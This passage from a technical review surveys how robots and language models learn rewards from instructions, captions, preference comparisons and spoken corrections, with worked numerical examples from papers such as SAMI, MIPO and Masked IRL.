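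Other methods use a similarity threshold instead of rules. *RzenEmbed* (2025) describes a general search model that drops a negative when it is too similar to the correct match. *SurgNarrator* (2026) applies the idea to surgical video, where neighbouring clips look alike but may show different steps of an operation. It trains on these neighbours as hard negatives, but leaves out candidates whose descriptions mean nearly the same as the correct one. CounterAlign uses a similarity band in a similar way for robot actions.

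A single threshold is hard to set. In the FALCON experiments, Kim and colleagues found that simple descriptions tend to get high matching scores and complicated ones low scores, even when both are correct. A threshold that suits "open drawer" may therefore miss the false negatives for a long instruction, while one low enough to catch them would discard good negatives for the short one. Kim and colleagues trained a small network to choose how similar the negatives should be for each example, which improved results on several image–text tasks. For robots, a method also can't leave out too many pairs, because those that look most doubtful include the hard negatives it learns most from.

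### Learning from labels that remain partly wrong

Some false labels will remain after any of these remedies. Their effect depends on what else the robot learns from. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robot arms with labels from small vision-language models, which compared pairs of images against a written goal.

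Müller and Kudenko observe that labels comparing two images are ambiguous when different aspects of a task compete. In one image, the gripper has lost the handle but the door is further open, while in the other, the grip is firm but the door has moved less. Which image is better depends on whether progress or control matters more. For their reference labels, they compared the object's position first and considered the gripper only when the object was in the same place.

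The models identified ties poorly. For each task, Müller and Kudenko tested a model on 10,000 comparisons of 100 images, including each image with itself. On two tasks, pressing a button and opening a window, the model never output "no preference", so it picked a winner in all 100 comparisons of identical images. On the four Meta-World tasks, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. On three kitchen tasks, a different model declared between 563 and 707 ties where only 100 existed. Models like these would be a poor way to find the ties needed in the cup example.

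The labels were right between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. The robots often learned faster with these labels anyway, because the labels only guided exploration. The robots also received a true reward for completing the task, and the guidance was potential-based, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and ran the door-opening task 20 times at each accuracy level. Higher accuracy led to faster learning, with a clear benefit from 60% upwards. Even with every label wrong, the robot eventually learned to open the door. When they added the learned score directly to the true reward, without the potential-based form, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison.

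A robot whose only reward is a match score has no true reward to correct errors in that score. The program's mistakes were also random flips, which tend to average out over many labels as long as most are right. The preference for the shelf over the sink is in the same direction every time, so it doesn't average out.

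## Instructions and recordings that leave the task open

A careful viewer could correct the false labels that come from overlapping goals, since anyone who watches a video of a cup going from the table to the sink can tell that the table is now clear, but this is impossible when the necessary information is missing. The instruction "put the cup away" doesn't specify whether the cup belongs in the cupboard or the dishwasher. A video of a hand pressing a heater's switch may not show whether the heater went on or off. In both cases the visibility premise fails, because the words and the recording don't contain enough information to tell a match from a mismatch.

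### One instruction, two intentions

Suppose 10% of the videos in a dataset have the caption "put the cup away". In 60% of these the cup goes into the cupboard, and in 40% it goes into the dishwasher. Every cook put the cup where they meant to, so the captions are true and the demonstrations are good.

The cupboard motion also occurs under other captions, such as "empty the dishwasher", and makes up 12% of all videos. The dishwasher motion occurs only under this caption and makes up 4%. The ratios that determine the optimal match score are then:

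| | Share of "put the cup away" videos | Share of all videos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into cupboard | 60% | 12% | 5 |
| Cup into dishwasher | 40% | 4% | 10 |

With these ratios, the model predicts that the dishwasher video is preferred two thirds of the time, although most of the cooks chose the cupboard.

The reversal comes entirely from the other captions, and changing them can remove it even when the people who said "put the cup away" want the same things. If no recording showed someone emptying a dishwasher, the cupboard motion would make up only 6% of the data and both ratios would be 10. If there were instead many "load the dishwasher" videos, so that the dishwasher motion made up 16% of the data and the cupboard motion still made up 12%, the dishwasher's ratio would fall to 2.5, below the cupboard's.

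None of these scores measures what a particular speaker wants. A person who notices coffee stains on the cup might choose the dishwasher, but a match score can fail to account for the stains even when they are clearly visible. If one careless cook puts a stained cup in the cupboard and captions the video "put the cup away", that motion has the highest possible ratio because it occurs under no other caption.

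Tests with reworded instructions, such as VLP's test with short phrases, don't usually measure this problem, because the intended task stays clear.

### Comparisons that depend on something hidden

Asking people to compare videos would avoid the distortion from other captions, but their answers would still depend on what each person had in mind. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input. It could be who is answering, or whether their cup is dirty.

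They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks the options by Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison against the others. The result holds under these conditions:

- The method draws the pairs uniformly at random from a finite set of options.
- In each context, the person picks the option that is worth more to them, with ties split evenly.
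- The number of comparisons is unlimited, and the model can give any score to any option.

One might instead want to rank options by expected utility, which is their average value over all contexts. The two rankings can differ, as an example from the paper's appendix shows. The numbers below are Siththaranjan and colleagues' own, with kitchen labels added:

| | Cupboard | Dishwasher | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
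| Value to 60% of speakers | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of speakers | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of speakers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The cupboard has by far the highest expected utility, and 60% of speakers prefer it to either alternative. But the dishwasher has the highest Borda count, because 90% of speakers prefer it to the sink. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons would predict that the dishwasher beats the cupboard about 54% of the time. If the sink were not an option, the cupboard would have the highest Borda count among the same speakers.

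The two rankings agree when the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting each option's value by an independent draw from the same distribution. Here it doesn't, because the cupboard's value varies between 0 and 10 while the sink's never changes.

No other way of processing the comparisons can solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with just two options. Suppose the first is worth 0 to everyone, and the second is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, and the first option would be better on average. But half the people prefer each option in both cases, so the comparisons look identical, because they record which option someone prefers but not how much they care.

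Labels from instruction matching don't meet the conditions of the Borda theorem. The method draws winners from one caption and losers from the whole dataset, so the pairs are not sampled uniformly. More importantly, the labels don't come from anyone's choice between the two options. The cook who used the cupboard, for example, never said whether the dishwasher would have been worse. The optimal match score does rank the options by their average chance of winning a matching comparison, but these wins reflect how the dataset was put together rather than choices by speakers.

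### When the candidates are not drawn uniformly

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without uniform pairs. Its model predicts the outcome of a simulation in which a robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it should not touch. The push can end in 12 ways, depending on where the cube lands, whether it touches the object and whether it falls. The true probabilities are known because the researchers simulated each situation 80 times, once for every combination of 4 friction levels, 4 control delays and 5 small position errors.

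The model started out accurate. It was then trained further on comparisons from a truthful judge, a program that compared two candidate outcomes with the actual outcome and chose the closer one. The hidden context is therefore the actual outcome. Of the candidates, 80% came from the model's own predictions, and the rest were drawn uniformly.

With candidates drawn this way, the scores with the lowest expected loss did not follow the Borda order in 107 of 153 situations. So the Borda result may not hold when some options appear in comparisons more often than others.

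The training also moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the 80 simulations. An outcome that never happens can still win a comparison, because it only has to resemble the real outcome more than the other candidate does. This effect doesn't depend on drawing candidates unevenly. Shi and colleagues tried four other ways of drawing them, including uniformly, and the misplaced probability was still 35 to 41 points. More comparisons didn't help either, because the distorted probabilities are the ones that minimize the loss.

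A model trained on the same comparisons with a different loss, one that accounted for the judge's rule, misplaced less than 1.5 points. So the comparisons were informative, and the distortion came from treating "closer to what happened" as "more likely". The experiment covers one simulated task, one small language model and one judge, and the model predicts outcomes instead of scoring behaviour. But the calculation of the optimum doesn't depend on the model.

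The cup example allows a similar correction, because the way matching produces its labels is also known. The optimal match score is lower for motions that are common in the whole dataset. Adding log p(A) back removes this penalty and leaves log p(A | l), which puts the cupboard ahead by 60 to 40, as the cooks' choices did. The correction would require an estimate of how common each motion is in the whole dataset, which is difficult for videos because no two are alike. The corrected score would also rank behaviour by popularity, so if most people in the dataset fumble with the drawer handle, fumbling would score highest. The majority's choice may also be wrong for the person giving the instruction.

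### Clarifying the instruction first

A demonstration can reveal what its instruction leaves out. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to rewrite ambiguous instructions before training a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well.

In their main task, a robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. Someone demonstrates a path and says "stay away", without saying from what. The method then works as follows:

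1. A language model, GPT-5, receives a description of the scene, the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points.
2. It looks for a fuller instruction that explains why the two paths differ. If the demonstration curves around the laptop, the answer may be "stay away from the laptop". If several readings fit, the prompt asks for all of them.
3. Another model, GPT-4o, decides which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the clarified instruction. For the laptop, these are the positions of the laptop and the gripper.
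4. During training, the method adds random noise to the numbers marked irrelevant and penalizes the reward model if its output changes.

The fourth step is the mask in the method's name. It keeps the reward from depending on coincidences, such as the person standing on the left in every demonstration. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked worse when the language model made mistakes, because a wrongly deleted number was lost completely.

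Hwang and colleagues tested clarification in simulation with six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. They shortened the instructions by leaving out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). The language model recovered the right meaning in 76.4% of cases. It gave an average of 1.12 readings per instruction, so it nearly always gave only one.

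Clarifying the instructions also improved the masks. Their F1 score, which combines the share of selected numbers that were relevant with the share of relevant numbers that were selected, rose from 0.670 to 0.783. Masks from instructions that were clear from the start scored 0.882.

The full method had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than an earlier approach trained on the ambiguous instructions. The win rate is the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward ranks correctly. This comparison combines the effects of masking and clarification, although clarification also helped each of the three reward-learning methods separately. The comparison somewhat favours clarification because Hwang and colleagues ran the language model five times and trained on the most accurate set of answers. Their real-robot experiments tested the masks but not the clarification step.

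The same approach would work well on the captions in the cup example. Given the cup's final location in each recording, a language model could change 60% of the captions to "put the cup in the cupboard" and the rest to "put the cup in the dishwasher". Instruction matching could then treat them as two separate tasks. For kitchen videos, a model would first have to recognize the objects in the images, whereas Hwang and colleagues supplied the objects' positions as exact coordinates.

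But clearer training captions don't help when a new speaker says "put the cup away" without demonstrating the task. In the simulated test, the reward models trained on clarified instructions were also evaluated with clarified instructions, so the benefit depends on having a demonstration that shows what the speaker means.

### Inferring what someone usually wants

A robot that has already watched someone at home may not need a new demonstration. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test whether AI models can use a person's earlier behaviour to work out their unstated preferences, such as always washing fruit before cutting it. They call these "implicit preferences", a term Li and colleagues use instead for labels inferred from captions.

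The benchmark contains 290 such preferences in simulated homes and other buildings. In each test, a model receives three recordings of past behaviour, a new scene and an instruction that leaves part of the task unspecified. The main experiments cover preferences about where things go or how to handle them, and preferences about the order in which to do things. Some models received videos, while others received a written list of the actions and objects so that they didn't have to recognize them.

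Xu and colleagues first asked the models to name the preference. The share of correct answers was:

| Model and input | Kind of preference | With past behaviour | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, written record | Placement and handling | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, written record | Order | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Placement and handling | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Order | 52.1% | 14.3% |

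Past behaviour matters most for the order of tasks, which common sense rarely determines. It adds much less to GPT-5.5's answers about placement, which are 82% accurate without any knowledge of the person. That accuracy suggests that many of the benchmark's placements are conventional, or that its scoring, based on keywords and similarity of meaning, is lenient. Guessing would work less well in a home with unusual habits. Recognizing a preference from video is harder, but models are improving. GPT-4V, an older model, averaged 43% over the two kinds of preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 58%.

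The models then had to plan, and Xu and colleagues counted how many actions had to be added, removed or replaced to turn each plan into the correct one. On placement tasks, whose correct plans average about 16 actions, GPT-5.5 made 6.1 errors when it planned directly from the past recordings. It made 2.4 when it first stated the preference it had inferred, and 0.1 when it was given the true preference, so almost all the difficulty was in working out what the person wanted. On ordering tasks, which average 36 actions, it made 12.5 errors with the inferred preference and 9.8 with the true one, so planning was also a serious problem.

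According to a rule-based check, the language models followed the literal instruction more than 95% of the time. Most of the plans that ignored the person's wishes therefore still addressed the stated task, so an instruction-matching score would be unlikely to rate them lower.

The video models' success depended partly on being tested in a familiar room. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 68.2% of the ordering preferences when the recordings and the test shared a room and its objects, but only 52.1% in a new scene. The benchmark also supplies the relevant recordings, whereas a household robot would have to find them among everything it had seen. All the behaviour is generated by a planner following one of the listed preferences, so it doesn't include people who change their minds.

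### One recording, two instructions

A clear instruction doesn't help if the recording doesn't show whether the task was done. Li and colleagues found this when they tested DecisionNCE on videos of people turning a heater or a stereo on or off. The hand moves almost the same way to turn an appliance on as to turn it off, and the model failed to tell the two apart. The model distinguished opposites such as "open" and "close" fairly well, because an open door looks different from a closed one.

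Suppose the captions "turn on heater" and "turn off heater" each cover 1% of the data. If the model could distinguish the two kinds of video, the matching kind would make up all of the videos under each caption and 1% of the data, so its ratio would be 1/0.01 = 100, and the other kind's ratio would be zero. If the two kinds look identical, the model scores them as one kind, which makes up all of the videos under each caption and 2% of the data, so its ratio is 1/0.02 = 50 under both.

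The score for a correct video is then log 50 (3.9) instead of log 100 (4.6). That is still far above the score of an unrelated video, so a test with randomly chosen instructions would hardly reveal the problem. But a robot told to turn the heater off would receive the same reward for turning it on.

Li and colleagues say the model needs to recognize the appliance's state at the start and end, which they consider extremely difficult without extra annotation. DecisionNCE already uses the first and last images of each segment, but a small indicator light may be hard to notice in them. Random segments can also leave out the moment the light changes.

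The cooks who narrated the kitchen videos usually knew whether the heater was on. This is another case of hidden context, but here the missing information is about the recording rather than the speaker's intention. The caption includes the heater's state, but the model can't connect it to anything in the images.

Physical contact causes similar problems. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces, the stability of a grasp or how much an object gives under pressure. Training on more videos of firm and weak grips won't help if the two look the same.

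The images can still help a model detect failures. In one test, Robometer judged 100 attempts by a robot arm, 70 of which had failed. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too early. Robometer's F1 score averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana. The test didn't measure how often the model could have noticed a poor grip before the object fell.

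Robometer also works from a sample of frames, which Liang and colleagues say limits its memory of particular events in long tasks. A brief press of a switch could fall between two sampled frames. The camera would still have recorded the press, so sampling more frames would help.

### Remedies for each side

The remedies differ in which kind of missing information they can supply:

| Remedy | Unclear instruction | Unclear recording |
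|---|---|---|
| Ask the speaker | Usually settles it | Helps only if the speaker knows the result |
| Use the speaker's earlier behaviour | Often helps | Does not help |
| Keep several hypotheses | Avoids false certainty | Avoids false certainty |
| Annotate the start and end states | Does not help | Helps if the images show the difference |
| Add sensors | Does not help | Helps with new recordings |

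Asking the speaker is the most direct way to find out where the cup should go, but it takes the speaker's time, especially if the robot asks separately about washing, cutting and putting away every item. Asking is also less practical when the recordings come from an archive, because the narrators may be impossible to reach. A robot can ask fewer questions if it uses someone's earlier behaviour, but it is then still guessing what that person wants today.

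Siththaranjan and colleagues keep several hypotheses open by predicting a range of possible values for each option instead of one score. They tested the method on answers from language models, with training labels that rewarded helpfulness in some comparisons and harmlessness in others. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of difficult cases, compared with 13% for a model that predicted a range and scored each answer by the low end of it. The range model was 66% accurate at recognizing helpful answers, and the ordinary model was 68% accurate.

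Caution of this kind doesn't reveal what the speaker wants. In the table of three options, the worst values are 0 for the cupboard, 1 for the dishwasher and 2 for the sink. A robot that considered only these values would choose the sink, although 90% of speakers prefer the dishwasher to it. The method would also detect little in labels from instruction matching, because a single set of scores already fits those labels perfectly. The hypotheses would have to come from another source, such as a language model that lists the possible meanings of "put the cup away".

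For the heater, a robot could likewise treat "on" and "off" as equally likely and look for more evidence before finishing. If the heater has an indicator light, annotators could mark whether it is lit at the start and end of each video, and the model could learn to detect it. If nothing visible changes when the heater is switched on or off, annotations of its state would correct the training records but would not help the model judge a new video.

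That case requires another sensor, such as a thermometer or a meter on the power supply. A force sensor in the gripper could distinguish a firm grip from a weak one. But nobody can add force readings to existing kitchen videos, so a reward model would need new recordings to learn what the readings mean for each task.

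## The same inference with written answers and spoken corrections

A written answer is easier to judge than a video of a heater switch because everything the writer produced is on the page. Researchers have applied instruction matching to language models, assuming that an answer written under one set of instructions fits those instructions better than it fits others. A related method infers preferences from the corrections people give while watching a robot.

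### Answers written under opposite principles

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, trained language models to follow written principles without preference labels or example answers. Their method, SAMI, calls a short list of principles a constitution. For summaries of Reddit posts, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes two principles, such as being concise and being comprehensive, and an opposite for each, such as being lengthy and leaving out important information.
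2. Choosing one version of each principle gives four possible constitutions. The method draws two of them for each post.
3. The model in training writes one summary under each constitution.
4. The method computes how probable each summary is under each constitution, and training raises the matched probabilities relative to the mismatched ones.

SAMI needs no separate reward model, because the match score is the log-probability that the language model itself gives to the answer. Suppose the scores for two summaries are:

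| | "Be brief" | "Be lengthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Brief summary | −20 | −21 |
| Lengthy summary | −24 | −22 |

One half of the loss compares constitutions for the same answer, as in a row of the table. The brief summary's own constitution has a share of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and the lengthy summary's has 0.88.

These shares give an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing the constitution helps to predict the answer. It is zero if the model ignores the constitution. For a query x and an answer y written under constitution c, the estimate is the average of

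log [ p(y | x, c) / mean of p(y | x, c′) over the constitutions c′ drawn for x ]

In the example, this is the average of log(0.73/0.5) and log(0.88/0.5), which is 0.47. On average the estimate can't exceed the true mutual information, and with two constitutions it can't exceed log 2, or 0.69.

The other half of the loss compares answers under the same constitution, which is the comparison an implicit preference supports. Under "be lengthy", the lengthy summary's share is 0.27, even though it fits this constitution better than it fits the other constitution. It is less probable than the other summary under both constitutions, partly because every extra word lowers an answer's total probability.

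An ideal match score for robot videos would subtract a term for how common a trajectory is overall, but SAMI's score doesn't. Fränken and colleagues derive this half of the loss by assuming that the sampled answers are equally probable overall. When they aren't, training raises the probability of the rarer answer. Fränken and colleagues also attribute the increasing length of answers to dialogue questions during training to this half of the loss.

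The process runs three times. Each round starts from the original model's weights, but the answers come from the previous round's model. The rounds use 256, 512 and 768 examples, with two, four and six weight updates. Fränken and colleagues keep training this short because a model that overoptimizes the loss can start to produce "gibberish".

### Win rates in 2024

In the first experiment, Claude Opus wrote principles about being helpful and harmless, and Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, which had not learned to follow instructions. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers better followed the principles. To correct for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, they averaged the result for cases where the trained model's answer was longer with the result for cases where it wasn't.

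After three rounds, the trained model beat the original on 66% of the questions from a helpfulness dataset and 77% of those from a harmlessness dataset. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of the original its developers had trained to follow instructions, it won 54% and 57%. With 250 questions in each set, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the 54% result could be a tie.

The second experiment used the summarization principles, written by either a weak or a strong model:

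| Model in training | Author of the principles | Wins against its original version | Wins against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

Using a stronger model to write the principles made little difference, so a weak model can write usable principles for a stronger one. Mixtral-8x7B was already slightly ahead of Mistral-7B-Instruct before training, so training accounts for only part of its lead.

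In the third experiment, Llama 3 70B learned from a more varied set of 15 principles, such as writing like a pirate. The trained model beat the original 60% of the time on these principles and 63% of the time on five it had not trained on. When the model first reasoned about how to apply the principles, the figures rose to 68% and 67%.

The win rates measure how well an answer follows its principles, which a model can improve without writing better answers. One of the dialogue principles is that responses should be "detailed and insightful". When asked how to make a pumpkin pie, the trained model offered "a detailed and insightful recipe", but the recipe was about as detailed as the original model's. The loss encourages a model to repeat the constitution's words, because this makes the answer easy to match to the constitution. The repetition may also lead a judge with the same constitution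 in its prompt to prefer the answer.

A follow-up experiment in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) supports this concern. It compared SAMI with DPO, the standard preference-training method, on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 preferred the SAMI model's answers 57.5% of the time when it judged how well they followed the principles. When it judged overall quality without the principles, neither model had a clear advantage, with win rates between 49% and 51%.

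SAMI also helped less with mathematics than ordinary training on example solutions did. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school-level problems by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for training directly on the step-by-step answers. Govande suggests that part of SAMI's training was wasted on formatting, because its loss gave "write in LaTeX" the same weight as "think step by step".

### Principles that allow the same answer

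The pairing premise requires the model to follow its constitution at least some of the time when it writes the training answers. Fränken and colleagues say SAMI needs at least a weak initial connection between principles and behaviour. Govande found this connection too weak in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and had to generate the answers with a stronger version.

The exclusivity premise fails more often because many of the constitutions overlap. Two principles with two versions each give four constitutions, which form six pairs. In four of those pairs, both constitutions contain the same version of one principle.

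For example, one dialogue constitution requires detailed answers and safe alternatives to harmful requests. Another also requires detailed answers, but requires the model to fulfil every request, ethical or not. Both call for the same answer to a question about pumpkin pie, so the correct result is a tie, but SAMI treats the recipe written under each constitution as a mismatch for the other.

Such errors can cancel in a fixed dataset, as they do for paraphrased captions. But a SAMI model writes its own training answers, so it can learn to create a difference that the principles don't require. If the recipe written under the safer constitution happens to include a warning about hot ovens, training makes such warnings more likely under that constitution, so the next round of answers may contain more of them.

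One of the published examples fits this pattern. When asked for pranks with a pen, the trained model first explained that its constitution ruled out illegal or unethical ones, then suggested drawing a doodle. A single example isn't enough to show that overlapping constitutions caused this. A simple test would be to pair each constitution only with its complete opposite, so that the two always differ in how detailed the answer should be.

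Principles written as opposites can also be more similar than they sound. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) used the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's editorial policies as principles and had a language model write the opposites. The first set mostly negated the policies in similar words. On a measure of the link between principles and good worked answers, the real policies scored 1.40 bits and these opposites scored 0.62. Rewriting the opposites as different procedures reduced their score to zero.

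Seneque and colleagues then trained a model with 1 billion parameters on each set, combining a loss like SAMI's with reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct answer format. GPQA tests difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions:

| Training | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Format reward and random noise, no matching loss | 18.3% | 33.9% |
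| With the first opposites | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| With the rewritten opposites | 20.5% | 50.2% |

The choice of opposites made a large difference on TruthfulQA, but the rewritten set led to slightly lower scores on GPQA. All GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they may partly reflect how often the model gave its answer in a readable form. TruthfulQA accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer, and the best model gave that reply when asked about eating watermelon seeds. These results come from one small model, and it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better knowledge.

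### Labels from a good prompt and a bad one

SAMI teaches a model to follow whatever constitution it receives, including undesirable ones. An earlier method, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), generates two answers to each question, one with a prompt for a harmless response and the other with a prompt for a harmful response. It always labels the first answer as better, without checking either. A preference model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model on the preference model's scores.

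The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the target quality but otherwise be nearly identical. If the harmless prompt were also more formal, for example, the preference model might learn to reward formality. Yang and colleagues therefore often changed only a short description in parentheses.

They compared RLCD with the more common approach of generating two answers from the same prompt and asking a language model which is better. Such answers are often equally good or bad, so a weak judge labels them almost at random. RLCD gives up these close comparisons in exchange for more accurate labels. Human evaluators compared the resulting models, with scores that add up to 9, so 4.5 means no preference:

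| Model that produced the preference data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.62 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.71 | 4.51 | 4.76 |

RLCD scored clearly higher than the approach with a judge when a small model produced the data, but its advantage nearly disappeared with a larger model, which was probably a better judge.

### Answers to the wrong question

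*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) introduced MIPO, a successor to SAMI that combines its matching with preference training. MIPO trains a model on pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer responds to the given question and the rejected answer responds to a different, randomly chosen question. For personalization, both answers address the same question, but the rejected one ignores the user's description or follows someone else's. If a user with a mathematics PhD asks about random variables, the rejected answer might be an explanation for a seventh-grader.

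The model learns from these pairs with DPO. Nam and colleagues show that the best reward for a question x and an answer y is

log p(y | x) − log p(y)

where both probabilities come from the original model. This is the same log ratio that instruction matching gives for robot videos, and it contains no term for whether the answer is correct. The probabilities stay fixed during training, so the model can't raise its reward by changing them. SAMI, by contrast, scores answers with the model it is training.

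On instruction-trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, MIPO improved personalization by 3% to 16% over prompting, and by 51% for one small model. It also improved results on mathematics and multiple-choice tests by 1% to 4% on average, and by up to 20% for the smallest Llama model.

The gains in mathematics are surprising, since a wrong answer to the right question counts as a winner. The method may help by strengthening the model's existing best guess. In MIPO's ideal result, the new probability of an answer is proportional to p(y | x)² / p(y). Suppose the original model gives one solution a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and both are equally rare as answers to other questions. The odds between them then rise from 2:1 to 4:1. This helps if the more likely solution is usually right, but reinforces the error if it is wrong.

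### Learning from a correction

A person watching a robot reach for a spoon might say "move farther from the stove". Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, led by a different Yang from the author of *RLCD*, infer two preferences from such a remark:

- The explicit preference is that the corrected trajectory is better than the original.
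- The implicit preference is that this correction helps more than other corrections would have.

The robot first has to learn what corrections mean. Each training example is a pair of trajectories and a sentence describing how the second differs from the first, such as "move faster". The sentence doesn't indicate whether faster is better. Training aligns the embedding of each sentence with the difference between the two trajectories' embeddings, much as DecisionNCE aligns a caption with the change between two images.

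Adding the embedding of "move farther from the stove" to the original trajectory's embedding then gives the embedding of an imagined, corrected trajectory, which the robot doesn't have to carry out. To learn the person's preferences, a reward model scores these embeddings and is trained on both kinds of preference with a Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose the original trajectory scores 0.2, the corrected one, which stays farther from the stove, scores 1.2, and a faster one scores 0.7. The explicit preference, for the corrected trajectory over the original, has a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. The implicit preference, for the corrected trajectory over the faster one, has a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. Training lowers the total loss by raising the corrected trajectory's score relative to both alternatives.

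All the scores come from one person's reward, so they can be compared across instructions. But the value of a correction depends on the original trajectory. If the reward were a linear function of the embedding, the original trajectory would cancel out of both comparisons, and moving away from the stove would be equally good however far away the robot already was. Yang and colleagues use a neural network, which can learn when the robot is already far enough away.

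### Simulated speakers and ten real ones

Yang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, cube lifting and button pressing. The encoders matched the direction of change to the sentence in 84.9% and 82.9% of held-out examples, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model then learned a simulated person's preferences from fewer queries than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. Using both kinds of preference worked better than either alone.

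This is weaker evidence for the implicit preference than it seems. The simulated person was more likely to mention a feature if improving it would raise the reward more, which is what the implicit preference assumes people do. The experiment shows that the loss works when people choose their remarks this way, but it doesn't show that real people do so.

Ten people then tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They gave 20 typed corrections in one condition and made 20 comparisons in the other, half of them starting with each. On average, survey scores were 23.9% higher for corrections, and each query took 11.3% less time because participants watched one trajectory instead of two. Ratings of the robot's best trajectory over the course of the study were also significantly higher for corrections (p < 0.05). Nine participants found corrections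 time-efficient and only one said the same of comparisons, but more people called comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for corrections).

The study guidelines gave participants the goal of picking up the spoon and avoiding the pan, and left only the speed to their own preference. The results therefore show that people can communicate a known goal efficiently through corrections, but provide less evidence about preferences that differ from person to person.

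*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to choose which trajectory to show next, based on how much the person's reply is likely to reveal. In a new study with ten people, survey scores were 8.31% higher than with randomly chosen trajectories, but the difference in trajectory ratings was not statistically significant. With only 32 trajectories available and 20 shown, the two methods selected many of the same ones.

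### Corrections that nobody voiced

Someone may want the robot to move both farther from the stove and more slowly, but mention only the stove. The implicit preference then ranks "farther" above "slower". This is harmless if the person mentions distance half the time and speed the other half, because the two then tie, as paraphrased captions do.

More generally, the loss gives the right scores if the probability of voicing a correction is proportional to the exponential of the resulting trajectory's reward, and the losing corrections are drawn uniformly from the rest. But people also choose corrections that are easy to phrase or that concern something conspicuous. If someone mentions the stove nine times out of ten even though both changes matter equally, the best fit gives "farther" a 0.9 probability of being preferred.

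This error is easier to correct than a false label in an archive of kitchen videos, because the person will see more trajectories. Once one of them stays well away from the stove, the person may have only the speed left to mention. The explicit preference then ranks the slower trajectory above the original.

Some of the losing corrections mean the same as the one the person gave. Yang and colleagues draw the losing corrections from a prepared list, and from their description, they exclude the given sentence but not its paraphrases. The button environment has 660 sentences about three features that can each go up or down. If the sentences are spread evenly, about one in six means the same as the given correction. These false negatives should do little harm, since paraphrases have similar embeddings and therefore similar scores. Another sixth mean the opposite, which makes them useful hard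 negatives.

The visibility premise limits the method more. The encoders can interpret only remarks about the kinds of object in their training data, and each training sentence describes one feature. Hirota and colleagues suggest using a language model to split a remark such as "slower and farther from the stove" into separate corrections. They give "Be careful around that stove" as a harder case, because it could mean keeping a greater distance, moving more slowly, or both.
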